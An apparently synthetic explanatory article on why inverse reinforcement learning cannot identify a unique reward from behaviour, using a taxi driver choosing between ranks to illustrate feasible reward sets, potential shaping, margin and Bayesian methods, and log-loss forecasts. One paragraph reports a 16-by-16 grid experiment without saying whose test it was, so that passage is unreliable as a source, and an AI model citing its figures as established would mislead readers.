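# Why inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous and why predicting behaviour needs a tie-breaking criterion

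## Inferring rewards in order to predict choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The agent may be a commuter, a helicopter pilot, an animal or a robot. Many papers call it the expert, but "demonstrator" is a safer word because the people in the data are often only competent.

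*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of travellers' route preferences in Google Maps as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Its developers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. In such work, the reward is often only a means of predicting which road the driver will take next, and getting from a reward to that prediction is less direct than it looks.

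### A driver with two taxi ranks

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of choices made one after another. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

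Suppose a taxi driver begins each hour at one of two ranks, the station or the airport, and can either work there for the hour or spend it driving empty to the other rank. An hour's work earns 1 at the station and 2 at the airport, and the empty drive earns nothing. The discount factor γ is one half, which is far too steep a discount for a real driver but keeps the arithmetic short. All the transition probabilities are 0 or 1. If the road sometimes jammed, some would fall in between.

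A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always stay" is a deterministic policy, because one action has probability 1 in every state. A policy that leaves any choice to chance is stochastic. The uniform policy gives all actions the same probability, which here means tossing a fair coin every hour. The discounted return of a sequence of rewards is the first reward, plus γ times the next, plus γ² times the one after, and so on. A driver who stays at the airport forever has a return of 2 + 1 + ½ + …, or 4.

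Two functions keep the accounts. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state, and for an optimal policy the two functions satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) in that state,

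where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In the example V is 2 at the station and 4 at the airport, which gives these four values of Q:

| State | Action | Reward now | Half the value of the next state | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Stay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Station | Drive | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Airport | Stay | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Airport | Drive | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the airport, the driver should stay. At the station, staying and driving both have a value of 2, so any policy that stays at the airport is optimal, whatever probability it gives to leaving the station. The uniform policy is not optimal because it leaves the airport half the time. Its value is 1.25 from the station and 1.75 from the airport. A finite problem of this kind always has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but it may have more than one.

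### The same problem backwards

Now suppose an observer does not know the airport earnings, x. The observer knows the two ranks, the length of the drive, the discount factor and the station's rate of 1, and sees the driver leave the station at once and remain at the airport. Going to the airport is worth x from the station, and staying at the station for good is worth 2. The behaviour is therefore optimal for any x of at least 2, so the observer has learned only a lower bound. If the station's rate were also unknown, a reward of zero for everything would fit the behaviour too.

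*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) states the general problem in the same form, as finding the reward that best explains a demonstrator's behaviour, given a decision process without its reward and either the demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded paths.

Real problems have too many states to infer a separate reward for each, so researchers usually describe states or actions by measured features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) did this for Pittsburgh taxi drivers in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They modelled a road network with more than 300,000 segments and described each path by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, so they had to infer only 22 weights. This makes the search practical but does not remove the ambiguity, because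 weights of zero still make every path optimal.

Control engineers tried to infer objectives from optimal behaviour long before machine learning researchers did, and two early papers already allowed for more than one answer. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and its constraints, looked for "the criterion function or functions" behind it, and solved some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took a fixed linear system with a single control variable and asked for all the quadratic cost functions that make a given control law optimal. His main theorem shows that a stable law is optimal for some such cost exactly when the size of the return difference, a standard measure of how much feedback alters a system's response, is at least one at every frequency.

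Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Russell (1998) brought the problem into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, partly to model human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms under the present name in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, called the size of that set "degeneracy", and proposed heuristics for picking one reward from it.

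### What people want the reward for

People infer rewards for at least three reasons, and an answer that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

Some researchers infer rewards to learn what the demonstrator wants, which is the usual aim in economics. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past data cannot show directly what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same owners would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. In a study like this, two rewards that produce the same behaviour today may imply different answers about who gains from the reform and what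 people will do after it.

Other researchers only want a machine that does as well as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and much else. They write that they could drive but did not believe they could confidently write down the reward for driving well. Their algorithm finds a policy that earns nearly as much as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward, though it may never find that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of those features along its paths. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn the same under any weights, so the algorithm can match the demonstrator's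 performance without finding the right weights.

The remaining purpose is to predict what the demonstrator will do. Ziebart and his colleagues wanted their taxi study to answer questions such as "What is the probability the driver will take this street?" With an answer, a navigation system could warn of traffic on a route the driver had never entered, or a hybrid car could plan its battery use.

The taxi ranks show that the last two purposes are different. Arora and Doshi propose measuring the error of an inferred policy by how much less it earns than the demonstrator's policy under the true reward. They point out that this error can be zero even when the two policies differ, if both are optimal. Suppose the airport pays 2, the driver always leaves the station for the airport, and the inferred policy always stays at the station. Each policy earns 2 from the station, so the error is zero,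 but the inferred policy is wrong every time as a prediction of what the driver does there.

An observer can predict choices without inferring a reward in states that the demonstrator visits often. Cao and colleagues note that the observer can estimate the policy by counting, because the share of visits to a state in which the demonstrator chose an action converges to the probability of that action. But no log of taxi trips covers every junction for every destination, and an inferred reward offers a way to predict the choices that are missing. For this reason, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, presents inverse reinforcement learning as the more generalisable alternative to copying actions.

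Counting also fails when the environment changes, and then the forecaster does need to know something about what the demonstrator wants. If a toll of 1 is added to the road from the station to the airport, the trip is worth x − 1, while staying at the station is still worth 2. A driver for whom reaching the airport is worth 2.5 will stop making the trip, and one for whom it is worth 10 will continue. The two drivers behaved identically before the toll, so no record of their past trips, however long, could tell them apart.

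A fitted reward can also mislead if the model omits something that matters to the demonstrator. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, warns that the reward may then reflect the demonstrator's beliefs or constraints. For example, a driver without an airport permit would seem to dislike the airport, and the forecast would fail once the driver got a permit.

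### Why a forecast needs a probability for every action

Drivers in the same position do different things on different days. A forecast that names one action cannot express this, so a useful forecast gives a probability to every action that is available. The standard score for such a forecast is log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to the event scores zero. With natural logarithms,

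−ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61, −ln 0 = ∞.

The last of these is a limit, since the loss grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. Suppose the driver leaves the station seven times out of ten and stays the other three. A model that gives driving a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. A model that is 99% sure of driving has a loss of 1.39, twice that of the coin toss. A model that is certain of driving has an infinite loss, even if the driver stays only once in a thousand times. On a longer route the losses at successive junctions add up, so giving zero probability to a choice the driver makes at any one junction makes the loss for the whole trip infinite.

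Any method that predicts by assuming optimal behaviour has a problem here, because a deterministic optimal policy allows only one action per state, while people in the same observed state choose different ones. Rawat and Rust call this "statistical degeneracy". Ziebart, Maas and colleagues met the same problem when they compared methods on the taxi data. One of these methods, maximum margin planning, finds weights under which the demonstrated path scores better than the alternatives by a clear margin. It can predict a likely path for a new trip, but it doesn't give the probability of the path the driver took, so log-loss cannot be computed for it.

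The share of correct guesses is a less harsh measure than log-loss and is enough for some uses, but it does not measure whether a model's probabilities are accurate. A navigation system needs accurate probabilities to decide whether a warning is worth the interruption, because a 5% chance that the driver will take that street may call for a different decision than a 60% chance. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) uses log-loss as its standard for this sort of problem, and much of the later work on prediction builds on it.

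### From behaviour to a forecast

Predicting behaviour by inferring a reward takes three steps. The first finds a reward that explains the behaviour, the second finds an optimal policy for that reward, and the third calculates probabilities from the policy. Only the third step has a single outcome. The policy gives the probability of each action, and multiplying these by the transition probabilities gives the probability of any path.

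Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, as the hidden airport earnings showed, and more data of the same kind does not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that a demonstrator's data cannot identify the reward without further structure. A single reward can also lead to many policies. If the airport pays exactly 2, the probability of leaving the station can be anything from 0 to 1.

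These two gaps affect prediction differently. As long as the ranks and roads stay as they are, the forecast is the same whether the airport pays 3 or 50, because leaving the station is the only optimal choice in both cases. But a unique optimal choice makes the forecast certain, so it incurs an infinite loss if the driver waits at the station for even one hour. If the airport pays 2, leaving and waiting are both optimal. A driver who leaves seven times out of ten is then behaving optimally, but so is one who never leaves, so optimality gives no forecast of how often the driver will leave.

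Ties are rare when rewards are drawn at random, but an observer selects a reward to fit the behaviour, and some of the rewards that always fit have many ties. Rawat and Rust note that generically only one action attains the maximum. In the example, the station has a tie only when x is exactly 2, and the airport only when x is exactly ½. Under a constant reward, however, all actions are optimal, as Cao and colleagues remark. Mixed behaviour makes ties harder to avoid. If the driver sometimes leaves the station and sometimes stays, and the observer assumes both choices are optimal, then the airport's reward must be exactly twice the station's. Every reward that meets this condition has a tie at the station, where the observer wanted to predict the driver's choice.

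## Many reward functions explain the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave a matrix inequality that specifies exactly which rewards fit an observed policy in a finite Markov decision process. Much of the later work on ambiguity starts from this inequality. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive it step by step in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*.

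Let the reward depend only on the state, so that a list R with one number per state describes it completely. For each action a, let P_a be the table of transition probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. P_π is the corresponding table for the observed policy π, and takes each row from the action that the policy chooses in that state. The values of the states under the policy then satisfy

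V = R + γP_π V, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1. The policy is optimal exactly when the demonstrator could not gain in any state by taking some other action once and then going back to the policy. The present reward and the factor γ are the same on both sides of that comparison and drop out. This leaves P_π V ≥ P_a V, or

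(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The observer knows everything in this condition except R. The condition is a list of linear inequalities, one for each state and each action the demonstrator did not choose in that state. The rewards that satisfy all of them form the feasible reward set. Because the inequalities are linear, the average of any two rewards in the set is also in the set.

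### The condition with two taxi ranks

Suppose the taxi driver now earns R1 for any hour that begins at the station (state 1) and R2 for any hour that begins at the airport (state 2), whatever the driver does in that hour. The driver can stay or switch ranks, and the discount factor is 0.9. The driver switches from the station to the airport and stays there.

The rows of P_stay are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of P_switch are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The driver's policy leads to the airport from either rank, so both rows of P_π are (0, 1). The inverse matrix has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10), which gives

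V1 = R1 + 9R2, V2 = 10R2, V2 − V1 = R2 − R1.

The policy differs from "stay" only at the station, so comparing them gives one non-zero entry, V2 − V1. Comparing the policy with "switch" gives the same entry at the airport. Both inequalities therefore reduce to R2 ≥ R1.

With R1 on the horizontal axis and R2 on the vertical, the rewards that fit fill the half-plane on and above the diagonal. The pairs (0, 1), (−100, −99) and (3, 3) all fit. The diagonal, which is the edge of the set, contains the constant rewards, under which every policy is optimal. A different discount factor would change the values but not the half-plane.

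If the observer treats everything the driver does as optimal, mixed behaviour at the station again means that the driver's options there must be equally good. In this case, only the constant rewards, which lie on the diagonal, make them equal. One slow morning at the station is therefore enough to rule out every other reward function.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) traces the ambiguity to three sources. First, a constant reward fits any behaviour, so no observation can rule it out. Second, rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to it in every state, doesn't change what the agent does. Third, the observed behaviour may be too limited to distinguish two rewards that really differ. Amin and Singh call the first two representational and the third experimental.

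Adding a constant c to the reward in every state raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) under every policy, so no comparison between policies changes. Multiplying the reward by a positive number k multiplies the left side of the matrix condition by k and leaves the right side at zero, so the condition holds for kR exactly when it holds for R. A negative k would reverse the inequality. Neither argument depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards related in this way lead to the same behaviour in every environment with those states. Amin and Singh compare the difference to counting in dollars or in cents.

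They therefore put each non-constant reward into a standard form by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by its range. The reward (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). In the taxi example, every reward above the diagonal becomes (0, 1), so the infinitely many rewards in that half-plane all represent the same preference for the airport over the station.

Adding a third rank introduces the experimental kind of ambiguity. Suppose the driver can also wait at the hospital, can reach any rank from any other within the hour, and always heads for the airport. The same calculation shows that the airport's reward must be at least as high as each of the others, but not how the station compares with the hospital. In standard form, with rewards listed for the station, airport and hospital in that order, both (0, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 0) fit. If the airport closed, the driver would go to the hospital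 under the first and to the station under the second. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can change the environment at will can remove this kind of ambiguity.

Constant rewards stay in the feasible set even then. An agent with a constant reward may do anything, including exactly what an agent who prefers the airport would do, so an algorithm that always identified constant rewards correctly would sometimes be wrong about the agent who prefers the airport. Amin and Singh's definition of success allows for this by requiring the algorithm to find the reward, up to scale and shift, whenever the true reward varies between states, and letting it return anything when the true reward is constant.

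### Potential shaping

More freedom appears when the reward can depend on the action and the next state as well as the present one. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is potential shaping. To see that it preserves the optimal policies, add up the extra terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

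[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after n steps only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) remain. The second of these shrinks to zero as n grows because Φ is bounded. Every path from a given state therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). All the Q-values in that state fall by this amount, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same.

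The new reward can look very different from the old one. For example, suppose the old reward is 0 at the station and 1 at the airport, the discount factor is still 0.9, and the potential is 0 at the station and 10 at the airport.

| Hour's move | Old reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at station | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Station to airport | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Stay at airport | 1 | −1 | 0 |
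| Airport to station | 1 | −10 | −9 |

The two rewards imply different things about what the driver enjoys. Under the old reward, the driver likes being at the airport, while under the new one the driver likes the trip there, gets nothing from staying and is heavily penalised for leaving. Both rewards make it optimal to go to the airport and remain there, and under both, taking the wrong action once in either state lowers the return by 0.9.

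Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also showed that shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the process. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping, in which every state has the same potential. When the transition probabilities are known, other changes can be safe too, because they only have to preserve the optimal policies of that one process.

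### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for each of several kinds of data, assuming the observer has an unlimited amount. It groups together all the rewards that would produce identical data. An application can tolerate the ambiguity if every reward in a group leads to the same result in that application.

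| What the observer learns | What can still change in the reward |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Anything that leaves the set of optimal actions the same |
| A policy that chooses better actions more often, by an exponential rule | Potential shaping; redistribution over next states |
| The exact return of every complete path | Shaping with zero potential at the starting states; rewards for moves that cannot be reached |
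| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for moves that cannot be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of paths | Rewards for impossible moves only |

Redistribution over next states means changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. For example, if the road to the airport sometimes jams, the observer could raise the reward for arriving and lower the reward for getting stuck.

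The top row leaves by far the most freedom of the five. You can build another reward that fits by choosing any number as each state's new value, setting the rewards of the optimal actions so that they reach that value exactly, and letting every other action fall short by any amount. If the demonstrator instead chooses actions by an exponential rule, the frequencies of the actions determine those shortfalls, because slightly worse actions turn up more often than much worse ones. So a demonstrator who makes mistakes in a known way reveals more about the reward than one who makes none. Likewise, we learn only the order of paths from a judge who always prefers the better one, but we can also learn the size of the difference in return if the judge's error rate depends on it. Both inferences rely on the errors following the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that people are rarely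 either perfectly optimal or random in quite that way.

The top row's requirement that the policy use every optimal action is an assumption about how the driver behaves when indifferent, and it changes which rewards fit. Suppose the driver always leaves the station. If the driver is known to use every optimal action, staying must be strictly worse, so R2 is greater than R1 and the diagonal drops out of the feasible set. Without that assumption, the driver might be indifferent and have chosen to leave anyway, so the diagonal stays in. Amin and Singh's result that a constant reward is always possible depends on leaving the assumption out.

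Most of these data are enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that they are no longer enough when the transition probabilities change. If the reward can depend on the next state, redistributing it among next states can give the actions whose transition probabilities changed any average reward in the new environment.

### Choosing the reward with the widest margin

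To get one reward out of the feasible set, Ng and Russell proposed taking one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. In each state, they measure how far the value of the demonstrator's action exceeds that of the next best. They add up these margins and subtract a penalty for the size of the rewards, so the method maximises

Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − the best Q of any other action in s] − λ Σ |R(s)|.

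Both sums run over the states, and λ is the penalty weight. The matrix condition must hold, and no reward may exceed a chosen bound Rmax in absolute value. This is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, explains that this type of penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and that a larger λ makes the estimated reward simpler.

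In the two-rank example, the margin is 0.9(R2 − R1) in each state, because the wrong action delays or interrupts the driver's time at the airport by one hour and the effect starts an hour from now. The objective is

1.8(R2 − R1) − λ(|R1| + |R2|).

Raising R2 from zero by one unit adds 1.8 to the score and subtracts a penalty of λ, and lowering R1 from zero by one unit does the same. If λ is below 1.8, every such step raises the score, so the method pushes R2 up to Rmax and R1 down to −Rmax. If λ is above 1.8, neither change raises the score, so the method sets both to zero. If λ is exactly 1.8, every reward with R1 at or below zero and R2 at or above zero scores the same, so the tie-breaking criterion doesn't choose between them.

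At a penalty weight of 1.79, the forecast is that the driver will certainly go to the airport. At 1.81, every policy is optimal, so there is no forecast, even though the driver's observed behaviour is the same. Below the threshold, the size of the reward comes from the bound, which the analyst chooses. Zhu and colleagues say one can assign it a "favorite positive number".

Zhu and colleagues prove that every such problem has a threshold of this kind. They leave the discount factor out of the margin, which moves the threshold in this example to 2. Cevher writes the margin in terms of Q, as above, in the lecture slides *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*. Zhu and colleagues suggest searching for a weight just below the threshold to get the simplest nonzero reward. With many states this can pick out a few important ones, but with two ranks the reward jumps from zero to the bound.

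The test used a grid of 16 by 16 squares, with moves that went in a random direction a tenth of the time. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and a random reward would score about 0. An optimal policy computed for the recovered reward agreed with the demonstrator's in 94% of the squares and differed in the other 6%, about 15 squares. The method accepts only rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. So unless rounding in the solver is to blame, the recovered reward must make more than one move optimal in those squares, and the planner chose a different one from the demonstrator. If the recovered policy were used to predict the demonstrator's next move, it would be wrong in all 15.

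### Maximum margin planning

Ng and Russell's programme requires a policy that is optimal for some reward, and recorded behaviour may not provide one. Zhu and colleagues warn that the programme will probably return zero if a demonstrator switches between conflicting goals. They therefore split the record wherever the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each part.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) took another approach in *Maximum Margin Planning*, which they applied to route planning for outdoor robots. Their examples are paths that a person has drawn on maps, and they look for weights w on features of the terrain, such as slope or vegetation. For each demonstrated path yᵢ they require

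w·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·f(y) + L(y) for every other path y.

Here f(y) is the list of feature totals along path y. L(y) measures how different y is from the demonstration, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. The more a path differs from the demonstration, the further below the demonstration it must score. The slack ζᵢ is how far the weights fall short of this requirement. The method minimises the squared size of the weights plus a penalty on the slack, so it returns an answer even when no weights meet every requirement.

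That answer can still be a poor basis for a forecast. Suppose a driver has two routes to the airport, takes route A on seven days out of ten and route B on three, and each route counts as a difference of 1 from the other. Let d be the amount by which the fitted reward prefers A. The slack on an A day is 1 − d, or zero if d is above 1, and on a B day it is 1 + d, or zero if d is below −1. The average for d between −1 and 1 is

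0.7(1 − d) + 0.3(1 + d) = 1 − 0.4d.

This falls until d reaches 1 and then rises, so the method sets d to 1 if the penalty on the weights is small enough to ignore. It would do the same for a driver who took route A on 51% or 99% of days, so the fitted reward doesn't show how often the driver takes route B. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, would give d = 0.4, which reflects the split, but the planner would still return route A every time.

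A demonstrator's clear mistakes are harder to handle. If a driver takes a route that is longer and has more hard left turns than another, and the analyst requires distance and turns to count as costs, no reward makes the chosen route better. Any positive weight increases the slack, so if this were the only example, the method would shrink the weights towards zero, where all routes tie. Ziebart and colleagues gave the "noisy and imperfect" nature of driving data as a reason to use a probabilistic model instead.

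Maximum margin planning can also do badly when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated optimal agents on a 24 by 24 grid and gave each algorithm ten paths of 50 steps. With 36 reward weights, maximum margin planning came within 0.85 of the true weights, against 6.05 for the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and his colleagues. But the optimal policy for its weights fell short of the demonstrator's value by 10.74, against 0.33 for maximum entropy. Choi and Kim attributed the poor policy to the small amount of data. The closeness of the weights is weak evidence of accuracy, because the true weights were small and the method penalises large ones. Still, a reward can be numerically close to the true one and lead to quite different behaviour.

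### A probability for every reward

Bayesian inference keeps all the rewards and gives each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a prior, which describes how plausible each reward is before the observer has seen anything, and multiply it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward. The result, after scaling so that the total is 1, is the posterior. For the probability of an action they use an exponential rule, which Choi and Kim write as

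P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, b)),

where Q* is the value of an action under an optimal policy for R, the sum runs over all the actions b in that state, and α expresses confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well.

In the taxi example, leaving the station is better than staying by 0.9(R2 − R1). If α = 1 and R2 − R1 = 1, the driver leaves with probability 0.71. When a driver leaves seven times out of ten, the observer no longer has to infer a constant reward, since a difference of about 0.94 fits that frequency at the same α. But the formula depends only on the product of α and R2 − R1, so the observer cannot tell a careful driver with a weak preference from a careless one with a strong preference.

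Several of the earlier criteria correspond to priors over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir show that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Choi and Kim extend this result to other methods by changing the likelihood formula. Maximum margin planning without its loss term corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and Ziebart's maximum-entropy method corresponds to a uniform one.

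Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that a uniform prior over rewards makes some policies more likely than others. Suppose there are two ranks, each of the four combinations of rank and action has its own reward, drawn at random between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. "Go to the airport and stay" is then the optimal policy about a third of the time. "Stay wherever you are" is optimal only about 3% of the time, because it requires the two ranks to give almost the same reward. An observer with this prior therefore strongly favours some policies before seeing any of the driver's trips. Lazzati and Metelli propose using priors that make all policies equally likely, then planning with the average of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

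Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. That policy is right for a robot that must act without knowing which reward is true, but the demonstrator may not follow it. Suppose the airport is better by 1 with posterior probability 0.8, and the station is better by 5 with probability 0.2. Under the mean reward, the station is better by 0.2, so a planner using it stays at the station, although the observer is 80% sure that the driver prefers the airport. Averaging the action probabilities instead, with α = 1, gives a probability of 0.57 that the driver leaves.

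Choi and Kim found a case where this happens with ordinary data. Five states stand in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero between, and the discount factor is 0.9. The optimal policy is to try to move right in every state, and the observer sees that action in all five. Yet even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean reward makes the returning action optimal at the left end. With a uniform prior, it also gives the wrong action in the second state. The exponential rule gives some probability to mistakes, so rewards outside the feasible set keep some weight, and here they move the mean outside the set. Averaging only rewards inside the set could not do this, because the average would stay inside. The most probable single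 reward gave the correct policy under both priors.

Under Ng and Russell's condition, a constant reward fits a driver who leaves the station ten times in a row as well as any other reward does. Under the exponential rule, however, a constant reward gives both actions the same value and therefore the same probability, so ten departures in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the airport is better by 1, the probability is about 1 in 30. The posterior therefore shifts strongly away from the constant reward, and the driver's behaviour seems to have resolved the ambiguity that optimality left open.

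But an optimal driver who is indifferent between two ranks need not choose each with equal probability. If the driver always goes to the airport out of habit when the two ranks are equally good, ten trips there have probability 1 under a constant reward, so they are no evidence that the airport pays more. Raising α to describe a more competent driver does not help, because two equal values give equal probabilities at any α. The observer must decide how an indifferent driver behaves before any trip can count as evidence for a reward.

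## A constant reward makes every policy optimal

Suppose a taxi driver passes the same roundabout on every trip and can leave it by the left, middle or right exit. Every exit eventually leads back to the roundabout, and each trip counts as one step, so the problem has one state and three actions. If every trip pays 1 whichever exit the driver takes, and the discount factor is 0.9, the return is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

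This sum does not depend on the driver's choices. A driver who always goes left has a return of 10, and so does one who picks an exit at random. In general, a reward of c per step gives a return of c/(1 − γ) under every policy, however many states there are. A discount factor of 0.99 would raise the return to 100 for every policy. Since all policies have the same return, they are all optimal.

Now suppose the driver goes left on 70% of trips, takes the middle exit on 20% and goes right on 10%. Here is how four policies do as forecasts of this driver:

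| Policy | Left, middle, right | Return | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's true frequencies | 70%, 20%, 10% | 10 | 0.802 |
| Uniform | 33.3% each | 10 | 1.099 |
| Nearly always right | 1%, 1%, 98% | 10 | 4.147 |
| Always left | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10 | infinite |

The uniform forecast gives each outcome a probability of one third, so its loss is always ln 3, or about 1.10. The true frequencies have an average loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80, the lowest of any fixed set of probabilities for this driver. The difference is about 0.3 per trip. For a record of 100 trips with 70 lefts, 20 middles and 10 rights, the true frequencies therefore give a probability nearly eight trillion times as high as the uniform forecast does.

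All four policies have the same return, so optimality alone gives an observer no reason to prefer one of them. An optimal policy can have any log-loss from 0.802 upwards, because shifting probability from the true frequencies towards "always left" raises the loss continuously and without limit while the return stays at 10.

Scoring forecasts by the share of correct guesses changes their ranking. "Always left" is then the best forecast, with 70% correct, while "always right" is correct 10% of the time. Both policies are optimal under the constant reward, so optimality still doesn't help the observer choose between them.

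### Any mixture of tied actions is optimal

A tie in a single state is enough to produce infinitely many optimal policies, as it did at the station when the reward for the airport was 2. If two exits both have a Q-value of 10, a driver who takes one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p has an expected return of 10p + 10(1 − p), which is 10 for every p.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves more generally that a policy depending only on the current state is optimal from every starting state exactly when it uses only actions with the highest Q-value in each state. The paper adds that it is therefore improper in general to speak of "the" optimal policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about environments where the whole history can matter. There too, an agent may randomise between equally good actions.

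The number of probabilities that can be chosen freely measures how much a tie leaves undetermined. Two tied actions in a state leave one free probability, because the probabilities must sum to 1, and three tied actions leave two. The optimal policies at the roundabout form a triangle, with "always left", "always middle" and "always right" at its corners and the uniform policy at its centre. A town with 20 such roundabouts has 40 free probabilities and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, deterministic policies. Grand-Clément also proves that the set of optimal policies is convex, which means that averaging two optimal policies state by state gives another optimal policy.

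Optimal behaviour can also depend on past choices, not just the current state. A driver who alternates between two tied exits is optimal, as is one who repeats yesterday's choice. The alternating driver uses each exit half the time, so a forecast based only on the state can do no better than give each exit a probability of one half, with a loss of 0.69. A forecast that also used the previous trip could predict the next one perfectly. Optimality allows such habits but gives no reason to expect them.

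### If the demonstrator takes every action, only useless rewards fit

For the driver at the roundabout, the feasible set contains only constant rewards, so an observer cannot discard them in favour of something more informative. The same argument applies to any demonstrator who is exactly optimal and takes every action in every state with positive probability.

Let π be the demonstrator's policy. The value of a state is the average of the Q-values of its actions, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes them:

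V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a).

Because π is optimal, no action has a Q-value above V(s). If even one action had a lower Q-value, the average would fall below V(s), since every action has a positive weight. All the Q-values must therefore equal V(s). Putting this into the definition of Q gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

If we add up these rewards along the path of any other policy, the later values cancel in expectation, as they do in potential shaping, leaving only the value of the starting state. Every policy therefore has the same return. The observer can choose V freely, so infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrator, but each is a constant reward plus potential shaping and makes every policy optimal.

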